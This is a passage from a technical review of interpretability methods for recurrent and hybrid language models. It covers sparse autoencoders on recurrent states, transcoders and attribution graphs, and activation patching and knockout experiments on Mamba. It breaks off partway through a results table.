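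The failure on Qwen3.5-4B is the most worrying because this model has the same kind of recurrent layer as the 0.8B model, where the method worked. Young used the same training procedure on the larger model but tested only one head. The SAE for that head had a lower reconstruction error than the one on the small model. Young concludes from this that it was well trained and that good reconstruction no longer guarantees good substitutes at this size.

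That conclusion is plausible, but the error comparison doesn't establish it. Squared error depends on how large the numbers in a state are. Within a single layer of the 0.8B model, it varied about fortyfold between heads, and the head used for the comparison had the largest error in the layer. The 4B head's error might be lower only because its values are smaller.

DeltaNet shows more clearly that meeting one of the two goals doesn't guarantee meeting the other. Some of its atoms pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the model's writes, with a median cosine similarity of 0.997, but did no better than deletion. DeltaNet has no decay, so its state accumulates a long history and a single write has little effect. Deleting a write caused a median KL divergence of only 0.00023, which left almost nothing for the test to measure.

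The atoms are also unstable. When Young repeated the training with a different random seed, fewer than 1% of atoms had a close match in the new dictionary, although the broad division into two groups reappeared. A researcher could therefore compare groups of atoms between training runs, but could not expect to find a particular suspicious atom again.

### Predicting an atom's effect

Young also derives a formula for how an atom changes a token's logit. Suppose we add ε w_i v_iᵀ to the state at one position. At every later token, the update rule multiplies this addition by α(I − βkkᵀ). If the later keys are nearly perpendicular to w_i, the part with β has little effect, and the addition only shrinks by the decay α. When a query q_t reads the state, the head's output therefore changes by about

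ε (product of the decays) (w_i · q_t) v_i

Following this change to the model's output gives

Δlogit ≈ ε · G · (w_i · q_t) · (v_i · u)

- G combines the decays since the write with a correction for the effect of later layers.
- w_i · q_t measures how well the current query matches the atom's key.
- v_i · u measures how strongly the atom's value favours the token. The vector u is the token's unembedding vector, converted to the coordinates of the head's output.

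At one head of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the formula reached a median R² of 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit) over eight atoms. A check with 50 atoms gave nearly the same result. But Young estimated G from the measured changes, so the high R² shows that the effects have the expected form but doesn't show that the formula can predict their size in advance. The fit was also good only for the top-ranked tokens, and R² had fallen to about 0.05 by rank 50.

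Predicting the effect of a new write was much harder. In 2,000 trials, Young used the formula to choose a direction that should raise a particular token's logit and wrote it at one position. The logit moved the right way 84.6% of the time, but the formula's predictions of the change were slightly worse than predicting the average change every time (pooled R² of about −0.06).

Writing the right direction into the recurrent state can be enough to steer a model. Young wrote the chosen direction at three consecutive positions, at three times the strength of a normal write. Target tokens that the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th then appeared in all 300 continuations, compared with a third without the edit. Lower-ranked target tokens never appeared. Young calls this the first steering of its kind in a state-space or hybrid layer, although Paulo and colleagues had already steered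 the states of Mamba and RWKV in 2024.

WriteSAE atoms could also change the style of a text. When Young amplified atoms in layer 9 of Qwen3.5-4B that were most active at sentence boundaries, the average number of line breaks in 400 tokens fell from 16.8 to 11.2. Young chose the strength after trying several, but the result remained significant after a statistical correction for that. A similar attempt at the head where the swap test had failed did not change the use of capitalized words.

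The steering method did not transfer to Mamba-2. In 3,600 trials, the edits never made a target token more likely to appear in the continuation. The formula's R² was −0.07 on Mamba-2 and −0.05 at the tested Qwen3.5-4B head.

### Is Mamba-2's update diagonal?

Young attributes some of the differences between models to the shape of their writes and describes Mamba-2's write as diagonal. The paper that introduced Mamba-2 doesn't support this description. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, define an update that, for one head, amounts to

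H_t = a_t H_{t−1} + B_t x_tᵀ

where a_t is a single number, B_t is a column of N numbers and x_t holds the head's P inputs. The original Mamba has a diagonal decay matrix, which Mamba-2 simplifies to one number times the identity. But the write is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one, just as in Gated DeltaNet. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) likewise writes Mamba's stored state as a sum of such products.

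WriteSAE's own figures also support this. Young gives the state of the tested Mamba-2 head as a 128 × 64 matrix, and multiplying a diagonal matrix by a vector can't produce one. The paper's text describes the Mamba-2 atoms as diagonal, but its training settings list them as rank one, so it is unclear which shape the experiment used.

Either way, Young's explanation needs revision. If the atoms were diagonal, they had the wrong shape, and Mamba-2 may need a better test. If they were rank one, the shape of the write can't explain why they matched Mamba-2's writes less closely than Gated DeltaNet's.

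The logit formula's failure on Mamba-2 is also harder to explain than Young suggests. Young says that architectures without the same multiplicative gate need a different coefficient, but Mamba-2 also multiplies each head's state by a single decay. Within the layer, the derivation should work even better for Mamba-2, because its update has no β term to neglect. The cause may be in the path from the head's output to the logits, or in how the experiment represented the write.

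### What a new kind of memory costs

An SAE describes an activation as a sum of a few learned parts. That idea carries over to recurrent states, but researchers have to redesign the components of the method that depend on the memory. Qwen could train residual-stream SAEs for its hybrids with the same procedure it used for transformers, but each new update rule may require a different version of WriteSAE.

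The shape of the dictionary is the first thing to check. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) compares DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet, RWKV-7 and Mamba-2, which all keep a matrix for each head but update it differently. *Triadic Linear Attention* proposes a three-dimensional state, so an atom would presumably need three factors instead of two. Mamba-3 uses complex numbers in its recurrence, and Young lists suitable atoms for it as future work.

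The training objective probably also has to change. Young recommends one that rewards atoms for matching the writes. Another option is to remove the state sink before training, so that the SAE has to describe the content. Neither change would guarantee that people can interpret the atoms. Researchers would also have to rederive the formula for the atoms' effects for each update rule.

Covering a whole model may also take more compute with recurrent-state SAEs, because each head might need its own dictionary, while one SAE on the residual stream covers a whole layer. Young reports that one standard SAE takes about 6 hours to train on an H100, a high-end AI chip. At that rate, training one for each of the 1,728 recurrent heads in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next would take more than 10,000 chip-hours.

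SAEs on recurrent models also need careful controls. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on the hidden states of a small Mamba that processes stock-market data. At first, the features identified rising, falling and sideways markets with an F1 score of 1.00. After the team removed the inputs that helped define these labels and stopped training the model to predict them, the score fell to 0.398. An SAE on an untrained Mamba scored 0.364, so training the model had added very little to the score.

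Another approach is to design memories that are easier to read. *HiPPO Zoo* (2026) argues that Mamba's selective updates make the structure of its memory hard to isolate, and proposes state-space models with explicit memory mechanisms. This would help only if developers adopted such designs.

WriteSAE's main examples are atoms for proper nouns, delimiters and factual passages, and none concerns deception or a hidden goal. A researcher who already knows what to look for can train a probe on the state or use Wang and Reid's Jacobian lens, neither of which needs a dictionary. WriteSAE is a promising prototype for finding something unexpected in the state, but it has so far passed its main test on only two of five models.

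## Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE shows which features are active at a token, but not how the model computed one feature from another. If a "Michael Jordan" feature is active in an early layer and a "basketball" feature in a later one, the SAE doesn't show whether the first led to the second. Researchers use transcoders and attribution graphs to trace such connections. Both tools need more from the model than an SAE does, so they are a harder test of whether interpretability methods can move beyond transformers.

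### How a transcoder works

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder structure as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input x, rather than to reconstruct x. Its prediction is ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec, where f is its list of feature activations, and training minimises the average of ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖². Its features therefore describe a step of computation rather than, like an SAE's, a vector at one place in the model.

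Each feature has two directions. Its encoder direction e (a row of W_enc) determines which inputs activate it, and its decoder direction d (a column of W_dec) is what it adds to the residual stream. *Transcoders* make it easy to calculate how an earlier feature i affects a later feature j at the same token. Leaving normalisation aside, *Circuit Insights* (2025) writes the direct effect as

a_i (d_i · e_j)

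where a_i is the activation of feature i. The activation changes from prompt to prompt, but the product of the two directions stays the same. With ordinary MLPs there is no such simple product, because the effect passes through thousands of neurons that respond nonlinearly.

The same concept often appears as a separate feature in several layers, which makes circuits long and repetitive. To shorten them, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

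ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′ ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} f_{ℓ′}

A cross-layer transcoder needs many more parameters than one transcoder per layer. For a model with 16 layers, it needs 136 decoder matrices instead of 16. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained one for the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100 chips. Their transcoders for this model and GPT-2 explained about 70–80% of the variance in the MLP outputs. The cross-layer design is optional, since Ameisen and colleagues write that one transcoder per layer, or even the MLP's own neurons, can also produce useful graphs.

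### Are transcoders better than SAEs?

The two methods are hard to compare on an ordinary model because nobody knows its true features. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) avoids this problem with a five-layer model, trained on children's stories, whose MLP has 8,192 neurons but allows only eight to be active at once. The MLP's output is therefore always a sum of eight known vectors.

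They trained an SAE and a transcoder to reproduce the output of the middle layer's MLP, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time. For each neuron, they then found the learned direction closest to its true output vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The SAE's reconstruction error was also 3.8 times the transcoder's, even though the SAE receives the output it has to reconstruct as its input. A plausible reason is that the transcoder's input determines which neurons are active, while the SAE has to infer them from the sum of their output vectors.

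The ranking stayed the same at other sparsity levels and with two other types of dictionary. But the test favours transcoders, because this MLP has almost exactly the form of a top-k transcoder. The gated MLPs in Qwen's models don't have that form, so transcoders' advantage could be smaller there. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If so, training a transcoder may add less than it seems to.

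### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph explains one prediction on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer transformer the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". A researcher takes six steps to find out how the model did this.

To build the replacement model, the researcher swaps every MLP for transcoder features and leaves attention unchanged. With the largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for the 18-layer model, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They tested only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident, so the share on ordinary text is probably higher. Still, the result shows how much the errors of individual layers can add up.

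For the prompt being studied, the researcher records each transcoder's error term, ε = MLP(x) − ŷ, where ŷ is the transcoder's output, and adds it back. The model with transcoders then has exactly the same activations and output on this prompt as the original model. This match doesn't prove that the two models compute the output in the same way, because the error terms are fixed and would not adjust if the input changed.

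Freezing the attention weights makes each head's output a fixed weighted sum of values, and freezing normalisation turns it into multiplication by a constant. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that this takes little work in software, where researchers detach these quantities so that the gradient calculation treats them as constants.

**Compute the edges.** The graph's nodes are the tokens' embeddings, the active features, the error terms and the candidate outputs. The edge from feature i to feature j has the weight

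A_{i→j} = a_i (d_iᵀ J e_j)

where J combines all the frozen routes from one feature to the other, through residual connections and attention but not through other features. (With a cross-layer transcoder, the researcher adds up one such term for each layer that feature i writes to.) Everything between the features is now linear, so the edges into a feature add up to its value before the activation threshold. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a graph in which they dominate explains little.

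Researchers **prune** the graph because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues' default settings typically remove about nine nodes in ten while reducing the share of behaviour explained by only 20%. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) keeps the features that account for 80% of the effect on the output, and then the edges that account for 95% of what remains. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group similar features by hand. In the acronym graph, this leaves paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and then to features that promote "DAG".

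To validate an attribution graph, the researcher changes features in the original model and checks whether the effects match the graph. For example, the graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, while the computation of the approximate size stayed mostly intact.

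Across the prompts tested, the intervention results generally matched the graphs, with some deviations. However, the interventions kept the attention weights fixed, so they could confirm the connections in the graphs but couldn't detect effects that work by changing where a head attends.

### Which steps depend on the transformer

Error terms, pruning and interventions make sense for any network. Only two steps, replacing the MLPs and freezing the token mixer, depend on the architecture.

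Most hybrids keep their MLPs, which map one vector to another at each position, so transcoders can replace them. In TransformerLens, the *qwen3_5* module, which adapts the library to Qwen3.5, lists an ordinary gated MLP, while the *qwen3_next* module lists a mixture of experts. A mixture of experts also maps one vector to another, so a researcher could train a single transcoder on the whole component, but the transcoder's features would also have to cover the choice of experts.

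The original Mamba block has no separate MLP. Freezing everything nonlinear in the block would turn each layer into a single linear map. The attribution graph would then connect the prompt tokens directly to the output, with no features in between to explain the output.

SAEs could supply the missing nodes. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) built graphs on a transformer from SAEs on the residual stream after each layer, using gradients to connect features in neighbouring layers. The same approach should run on Mamba, for which Wang and colleagues have already trained an SAE after every block. But these edges pass through the layer's nonlinear computation, so they may hold only for very similar prompts. Kamath and colleagues accepted this risk for transformers because their alternatives accumulated larger reconstruction errors.

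### An edge through a gated recurrence

An attribution graph also needs a token mixer that becomes linear after freezing. Attention meets this condition, and so does a gated linear recurrence. Take a simple one, without the delta rule:

S_t = α_t S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ

o_t = S_tᵀ q_t

Here S_t is the recurrent state, α_t is the decay gate, and o_t is what the layer reads from the state at token t. Suppose the state is empty at the start. Substituting the update into itself again and again gives

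S_t = Σ_{s ≤ t} (α_{s+1} ⋯ α_t) k_s v_sᵀ

Each earlier token's contribution is still in the state, multiplied by all the decays since that token. Reading this sum with the query gives

o_t = Σ_{s ≤ t} c_{t,s} v_s, where c_{t,s} = (α_{s+1} ⋯ α_t)(k_s · q_t)

Freezing the gates, keys and queries makes each c_{t,s} a fixed number, like a frozen attention weight. The output is then linear in the values, and each value is linear in the residual stream at its token.

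Suppose a feature is active three tokens before the one we want to explain. The gates at the three later tokens are all 0.9, and the earlier key and the current query have a dot product of 0.5. The coefficient is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.3645

Now let the feature's activation be 2.0. Its decoder direction passes through the layer's value map W_v and output map W_o before it meets the encoder direction of the later feature, and we assume that this product, e_jᵀ W_o W_v d_i, is 0.8. The edge is then

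2.0 × 0.3645 × 0.8 ≈ 0.583

A real layer has several heads, and the edge is the sum over all of them. WriteSAE's logit formula describes a similar path, but starts from a write to the state instead of from a feature.

Unlike attention weights, these recurrence coefficients can be negative and don't have to sum to a fixed total. The softmax makes an attention head's weights sum to one, so a head that gives more weight to one token must give less to the others.

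### Adding the delta rule, convolutions and output gates

Gated DeltaNet also erases part of what it stored under the current key. Its full update can be written as

S_t = M_t S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ, where M_t = α_t(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ)

The same unrolling works, with matrices in place of the simple decays:

c_{t,s} = β_s q_tᵀ M_t M_{t−1} ⋯ M_{s+1} k_s

This is still a single number for each pair of tokens in each head. The earlier example, with the write strength β_s set to 1, shows what the extra term does. If all three later keys are perpendicular to the first one, nothing gets erased and the edge is still 0.583. If one of the three tokens has the same key as the first and a write strength of 0.5, the layer erases half of the old value and the edge falls to 0.292. If that token's write strength is 1, the layer erases all of the old value and the edge falls to zero.

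The short convolution is easier to handle, because it is already linear. It mixes each token's value with those of its last few neighbours, so a feature can enter the state at its own token and again at the next few. The researcher has to add up the contributions from these routes.

However, a nonlinear function called SiLU usually follows the convolution. *LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) splits Mamba's output into contributions from individual tokens, but Pitorro and Treviso point out that SiLU makes an exact split impossible. For example, if two neighbouring tokens each contribute 1, SiLU gives SiLU(2) ≈ 1.76, while SiLU(1) + SiLU(1) ≈ 1.46. They used an approximation that applies SiLU to each token's contribution separately and adds the results. They also retrained Mamba without SiLU, which removed the error and, they report, did not reduce performance.

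Another way around the problem is to freeze part of SiLU. SiLU(x) is x multiplied by the sigmoid σ(x), so a researcher can hold σ(x) at the value it took on the prompt. Each neighbour in the example then contributes about 0.88, and these contributions add up to the correct total. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024) rewrites SiLU in this form and combines it with the convolution, the recurrence, the gate and the normalisation, so that a whole Mamba, Mamba-2 or Griffin layer becomes one linear map that depends on the input.

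The output gate multiplies each entry of the layer's result by a number computed from the current token. Freezing the gate keeps the layer linear, but makes interactions between features harder to describe across prompts. In ordinary attention, the product through the value and output maps is the same on every prompt, and only the attention weight changes. In a hybrid, the output gate sits between those two maps, so the product would also change from prompt to prompt. Even the full-attention layers of Qwen3.5 seem to have such a gate, because TransformerLens has to split a double-width projection into queries and a gate.

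| Token mixer | What the researcher freezes | Coefficient from token s to token t |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Attention weights | a_{t,s} |
| Gated linear recurrence | Decays, keys, queries | (α_{s+1} ⋯ α_t)(k_s · q_t) |
| Gated DeltaNet | Decays, keys, queries, write strengths, SiLU factors, normalisation, output gate | β_s q_tᵀ M_t ⋯ M_{s+1} k_s, before the output gate |
| Mamba | Ā, B̄, C, SiLU factors, gate | C_t Ā_t ⋯ Ā_{s+1} B̄_s in each channel, before the gate |

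A researcher wouldn't need to calculate these coefficients one by one. Detaching the frozen quantities before they enter the recurrence and then computing gradients as usual should be enough. The mathematics is therefore a small obstacle for Gated DeltaNet hybrids, and the larger question is how much of the explanation is in the frozen quantities.

### What freezing hides

A graph with frozen attention shows what information moved between tokens, but not why the model moved it. Kamath and colleagues write that this makes the graphs useless for many prompts. In their example, Claude 3.5 Haiku reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and continues with "Sally". The original kind of graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output. This shows that the model said "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why it attended to that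 word instead of another.

The same happened with a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The graph connected the letter B in the question to the answer B, but it left out how the model identified B as correct, which is probably the part a safety researcher would care about most.

Freezing a recurrent layer hides more than freezing attention does. An attention weight depends directly on one query and the keys it is compared with. In a gated recurrence, the coefficient between two tokens also depends on the gate at every token in between. Suppose a paragraph break makes the decay gate drop close to zero, and the layer forgets an earlier warning. The graph would show only a very weak edge from the warning, and no edge showing that the paragraph break caused the forgetting.

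The edges could also become inaccurate sooner when a researcher intervenes on the model. Changing a token's key in an attention layer affects how much later tokens attend to that token and, through the softmax, to the others. Changing the decay at one token in a recurrent layer rescales everything the state held at that point, and all later tokens inherit the change. Researchers could test whether these effects are large enough to matter by repeating each intervention with the gates frozen and then free to change.

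### Explaining attention weights

Kamath and colleagues addressed the problem for attention with query-key attributions. Before the softmax, an attention score is a product of the residual stream at two tokens:

score_{t,s} = x_tᵀ W_QK x_s

where W_QK combines the query and key matrices. An SAE describes each of the two vectors as a sum of features, plus a bias and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of features:

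a_i a_j (d_iᵀ W_QK d_j)

Here feature i is active at the current token and feature j at the earlier one. The terms, including those for biases and errors, add up to the score. Sorting them by size shows which pairs of features made the head attend to the earlier token.

The researcher also needs to know which heads carried each edge. This is difficult with transcoders because features several layers apart can influence each other through a huge number of chains of heads. Kamath and colleagues therefore put SAE features after every layer, so that only one attention layer separates neighbouring features. They could then split each edge into a contribution from each head.

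In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, the team changed the strength of the "name of an aunt or uncle" features only where those heads, between 3% and 10% of all heads, used them as keys. Removing the features made the model guess common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". In the multiple-choice question, the important heads attended to a feature for correct answers, and the team could change the model's choice by moving that feature to a wrong answer.

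Query-key attributions explain a head's attention scores, but not how those scores compete in the softmax. A head may attend to one token because the alternatives scored low, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand.

Complete replacement models also replace the attention layers. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes one that OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, built for the transformer Qwen3-1.7B. Its graphs contain transcoder features for the MLPs and, for the attention layers, features from a method called low-rank sparse attention. For each attention feature, a researcher can see which pairs of features made it attend from one position to another. But Draye and colleagues still list frozen attention as the first limitation of their library, so these fixes are not yet standard even for transformers.

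### What an equivalent for gates would need

A similar repair for recurrent layers would have to explain the match between keys and queries, the decay, the erasing and the output gate. Research on Mamba's implicit attention provides some of the groundwork.

*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) unrolls Mamba's recurrence into a table of weights between tokens, similar to an attention matrix. The weights leave out the convolution and the gate, which seems to make them less accurate. On a copying task with known correct connections, Pitorro and Treviso's more complete method reached an average precision of 0.86 on Mamba-2, compared with 0.49 for these weights.

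There are also far too many tables to read. A small vision version of Mamba has 384 per layer, one for each channel, while a comparable transformer has three, one for each head. Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet share one decay across each head, so they have considerably fewer.

These methods show how strongly tokens influence one another, but a method for repairing attribution graphs would have to trace those influence weights back to features. The method of Kamath and colleagues should carry over to keys and queries with few changes. Once the researcher freezes the SiLU factors and the scaling of the vectors, the dot product k_s · q_t has the same form as an attention score. It is a little easier to interpret because there is no softmax, so tokens do not compete for weight.

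The decay needs a different approach, but a logarithm turns the product of the gates into a sum:

ln(α_{s+1} ⋯ α_t) = ln α_{s+1} + ⋯ + ln α_t

Each intermediate token then has its own share of the forgetting. Three gates of 0.9 contribute about −0.105 each. If one of them were 0.3, it would contribute −1.204, or 85% of the total, and the researcher would know which token to examine. Ali and colleagues' formula for Mamba already has this structure, with a sum over the intermediate tokens inside an exponential. Since the model computes each gate by applying a fixed function to a linear reading of the current token, the researcher could split that reading into contributions from features.

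Erasing is harder, because it depends on how the keys of three tokens relate to one another. If the keys overlap only slightly, the coefficient in Gated DeltaNet is approximately

c_{t,s} ≈ β_s (α_{s+1} ⋯ α_t) [k_s · q_t − Σ_m β_m (k_s · k_m)(k_m · q_t)]

where m runs over the tokens after s, up to and including t. Each term in the sum shows how much one later token erased. To explain such a term, a researcher would need attributions between keys as well as between keys and queries. When the keys overlap a lot, the approximation fails, because one token can erase part of what another has already changed.

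The output gate has a separate value for every entry of the vector, so listing the features behind each value would produce far too much to read. A researcher would have to combine the entries according to their effect on a particular edge.

No published work seems to have tested feature attributions for gates of this kind, and they may not be worth the effort for every head. If a head's decay hardly changes between prompts, freezing it hides very little. A researcher could check this first by recording the gates on ordinary text.

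### Attempts outside ordinary language models

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) extended transcoders and attribution graphs to images in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*. They trained a transcoder for every MLP in the language part of Gemma-3-4B, which accepts images as well as text. The resulting graphs connect parts of an image to words, and the researchers used them to study, for example, how the model miscounts the fingers on a six-fingered hand. However, they ran their interventions on the replacement model, so their results are weaker evidence about the original model than those of Ameisen and colleagues.

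In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) replaced MLPs in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Classification accuracy held up when they replaced the later layers, or only the computation for the token that summarises the whole image. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts the method to an image-generating diffusion model.

The studies show that the method can handle images and tokens that attend in both directions. But all three models use attention as their token mixer, so the studies don't test the method with a different one.

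No published study seems to have built a feature-level attribution graph on a recurrent or hybrid language model. The closest work, *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), traces the responses of the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B back through its attention and Gated DeltaNet layers. It scores each prompt token by how much that token supported or opposed the response. Because it doesn't use features, it shows which tokens mattered but not what the model computed from them.

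DeltaTrace is still relevant because it doesn't freeze the gates. It measures the probability of one fixed response under the model, once with the original prompt and once with the chosen tokens masked. It then divides the difference between the two scores among everything that changed. Suppose masking lowers an output gate from 0.8 to 0.2, and the number it multiplies from 3 to 1. The product falls from 2.4 to 0.2, a change of 2.2. DeltaTrace assigns 1.0 of this to the number and 1.2 to the gate. With the gate frozen at 0.8, the number would account for 1.6 and the remaining 0.6 would go unexplained.

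DeltaTrace worked about as well on the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B as on the transformer Qwen3-8B. In tasks where the model has to follow a chain of variable assignments, DeltaTrace found on average 89% of the relevant tokens on the hybrid and 88% on the transformer. On the hybrid, it also did better than an earlier method, FlashTrace, on 9 of 13 tasks by one measure of faithfulness and on 12 of 13 by another. It did worse on both measures only when the model had to look up eight different keys at once.

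A researcher could in principle combine this approach with transcoders by dividing the change among features instead of tokens. The resulting graph would include the effects of the gates, but choosing a different masked prompt for comparison could change the explanation. A graph with frozen gates doesn't have that problem, so it would make sense to build both kinds on the same hybrid and test their edges with the same interventions.

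## Finding circuits by intervention in Mamba and hybrid models

Attribution graphs are hard to build on Mamba, but a researcher can also trace a computation by overwriting some of a model's activations and letting the rest of the model run. This method depends very little on the architecture, so it should work on recurrent and hybrid models as well as transformers.

The drawback of finding circuits by intervention is that the researcher needs a hypothesis first. They have to choose a behaviour, write pairs of prompts that isolate it and often run the model thousands of times. With attribution graphs, they can build a graph for a single prompt and see which features appear in it.

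### Activation patching and ablation

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one from another run to measure its causal effect. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Eiffel Tower prompt and replaces one activation with the corresponding saved one. If the model now answers "Rome", that activation carried the identity of the landmark.

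Ablation removes an activation's information instead of swapping it. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists several ways to do this, such as replacing the activation with zeros, an average, or the activation from a different prompt. Zeros and averages can put the model in a condition that never occurs in normal use, so many researchers prefer activations from a real prompt.

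The direction of a patch also matters. Copying a normal activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer, while copying a corrupted activation into a normal run tests whether the normal activation is necessary. The two tests can give different results if the model has another way to produce the answer.

Researchers developed these methods on transformers. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) traces them to causal mediation analysis and credits Meng and colleagues with a 2022 version that corrupts the prompt with random noise. Path patching, a later refinement, changes an activation's influence along only one chosen route through the network.

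### A circuit for names in Mamba

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested whether these tools would work on a 48-layer Mamba with 370 million parameters. One of its prompts is "Friends Isaac, Lucas and Lauren went to the office ...", and the correct next word is "Lucas". The model got about 96% of such prompts right.

For each prompt, they made a corrupted version by changing one name so that the answer changed too. They scored each patch by

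score = (d_patched − d_corrupted) / (d_clean − d_corrupted)

where d is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the corrupted prompt's answer. A score of 1 means the patch had no effect, and 0 means the model behaved as if it had read the corrupted prompt.

They first patched the input of each layer at each token position, which takes 960 patches for a 20-token prompt. Layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects. Setting each layer's output to zero identified the same two layers.

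The next step needed adapting to Mamba. In a transformer, only attention moves information between tokens, so researchers can block that movement there. A Mamba layer moves information between tokens by two routes, the short convolution and the recurrence. Because the recurrence comes after the convolution, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could cut off both routes by feeding activations from the corrupted prompt into the convolution at every position.

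They did this in every layer, then restored the layers one at a time, each time choosing the one that improved accuracy most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layers 39 and 15 were in every restored set, but layer 0 was in only 18% of them, so layer 0 seems to process each token mostly on its own.

Patching parts of the convolution in layer 39 showed that the convolution moves information about each name one token forward before the layer stores it in the recurrent state. Wang and colleagues found the same shift in layer 17 of a smaller Mamba, so it doesn't seem to be specific to one training run.

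Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also averaged the inputs to layer 39's recurrence for each name. When they subtracted one name's average and added another's, the model preferred the new name more than 95% of the time. Averages from the three names in the first sentence were interchangeable with each other, but much less so with those from the repeated names in the second. Layer 39's convolution doesn't reach back far enough to tell the two sentences apart, so some earlier layer must mark the repeated names.

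They also adapted an automatic method, edge attribution patching, which estimates the importance of the link between any two layers. Let o_i be the output of layer i, c_i its output on the corrupted prompt, and x_j the input of a later layer j. Patching the link changes x_j to x_j − o_i + c_i, so the effect on the score is approximately

(c_i − o_i) · ∂score/∂x_j

A 48-layer model has 1,128 pairs of layers, so testing each link at 20 positions would take more than 22,000 runs. According to *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025), the gradient method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso averaged the gradient over several partial patches to improve the estimate, and kept a separate value for each token position instead of adding the values up.

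They conclude that their work gives initial evidence that circuit tools work well on Mamba. The tools do run well on it, but the work recovered only part of the circuit. They don't know what layer 15 does, how earlier layers mark the repeated names, or how later layers turn layer 39's output into an answer. The automatically found circuit also isn't small, because most layers up to layer 40 still receive the names directly from the token embeddings.

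### Blocking one token from another

Some interventions, such as attention knockout, depend on attention. In attention knockout, a researcher sets the attention weight between two tokens to zero so that the later token can't read from the earlier one in that layer. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) tried to do the same in Mamba-2.8b by subtracting one token's contribution from a later state, but the model could often still use information from the blocked token.

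The convolution is a likely reason. If it often moves information about a name to the next token, blocking only the name's own position could miss most of that information.

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*. They unrolled the recurrence into a table of coefficients between tokens, as in an attribution graph, and set chosen entries to zero in nine consecutive layers. They tested this on 672 facts that all their models recalled correctly, such as who owns Beats Music.

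Blocking the last token from receiving information from the subject ("Beats Music") in the later middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and the transformer GPT-2. The relation words ("is owned by") mattered mainly in the early layers of GPT-2 but in the later layers of the Mamba models. GPT-2 also depended strongly on the first token of the prompt, but the Mamba models did not. Two other transformers, Llama 3 and Mistral, followed the same pattern as GPT-2.

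A further experiment separated channels of the state by how fast they decay. Blocking the slowest third had about the same effect as blocking every channel, while blocking the fastest third had almost no effect. This experiment was possible only because the model was recurrent, since attention has no such decay rates.

When Endy and colleagues stopped the last token from reading its own entry in the last nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. This is hard to explain, and they leave it to future work. The result suggests that a knockout can push Mamba into unusual behaviour, so a large effect doesn't necessarily show how the model normally works.

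### Similar accuracy, different mechanisms

Patching can also show whether two architectures solve the same task in the same way. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small models from scratch on associative recall. In this task, a model reads key-value pairs, such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1", then a key, such as "C", and has to answer with the matching value, "3". The actual prompts had 32 pairs.

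The team corrupted the key in the relevant pair, then restored the original activation at one token between layer 0 and layer 1. If restoring it at the value ("3") brings the answer back, the model is using induction, in which layer 0 stores the key together with its value and layer 1 looks it up. If restoring it at the final query brings the answer back, layer 0 has retrieved the answer by itself.

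The table shows the probability of the correct answer, in percent, for the widest models. The Based model alternates short convolutions with linear attention.

| Architecture | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
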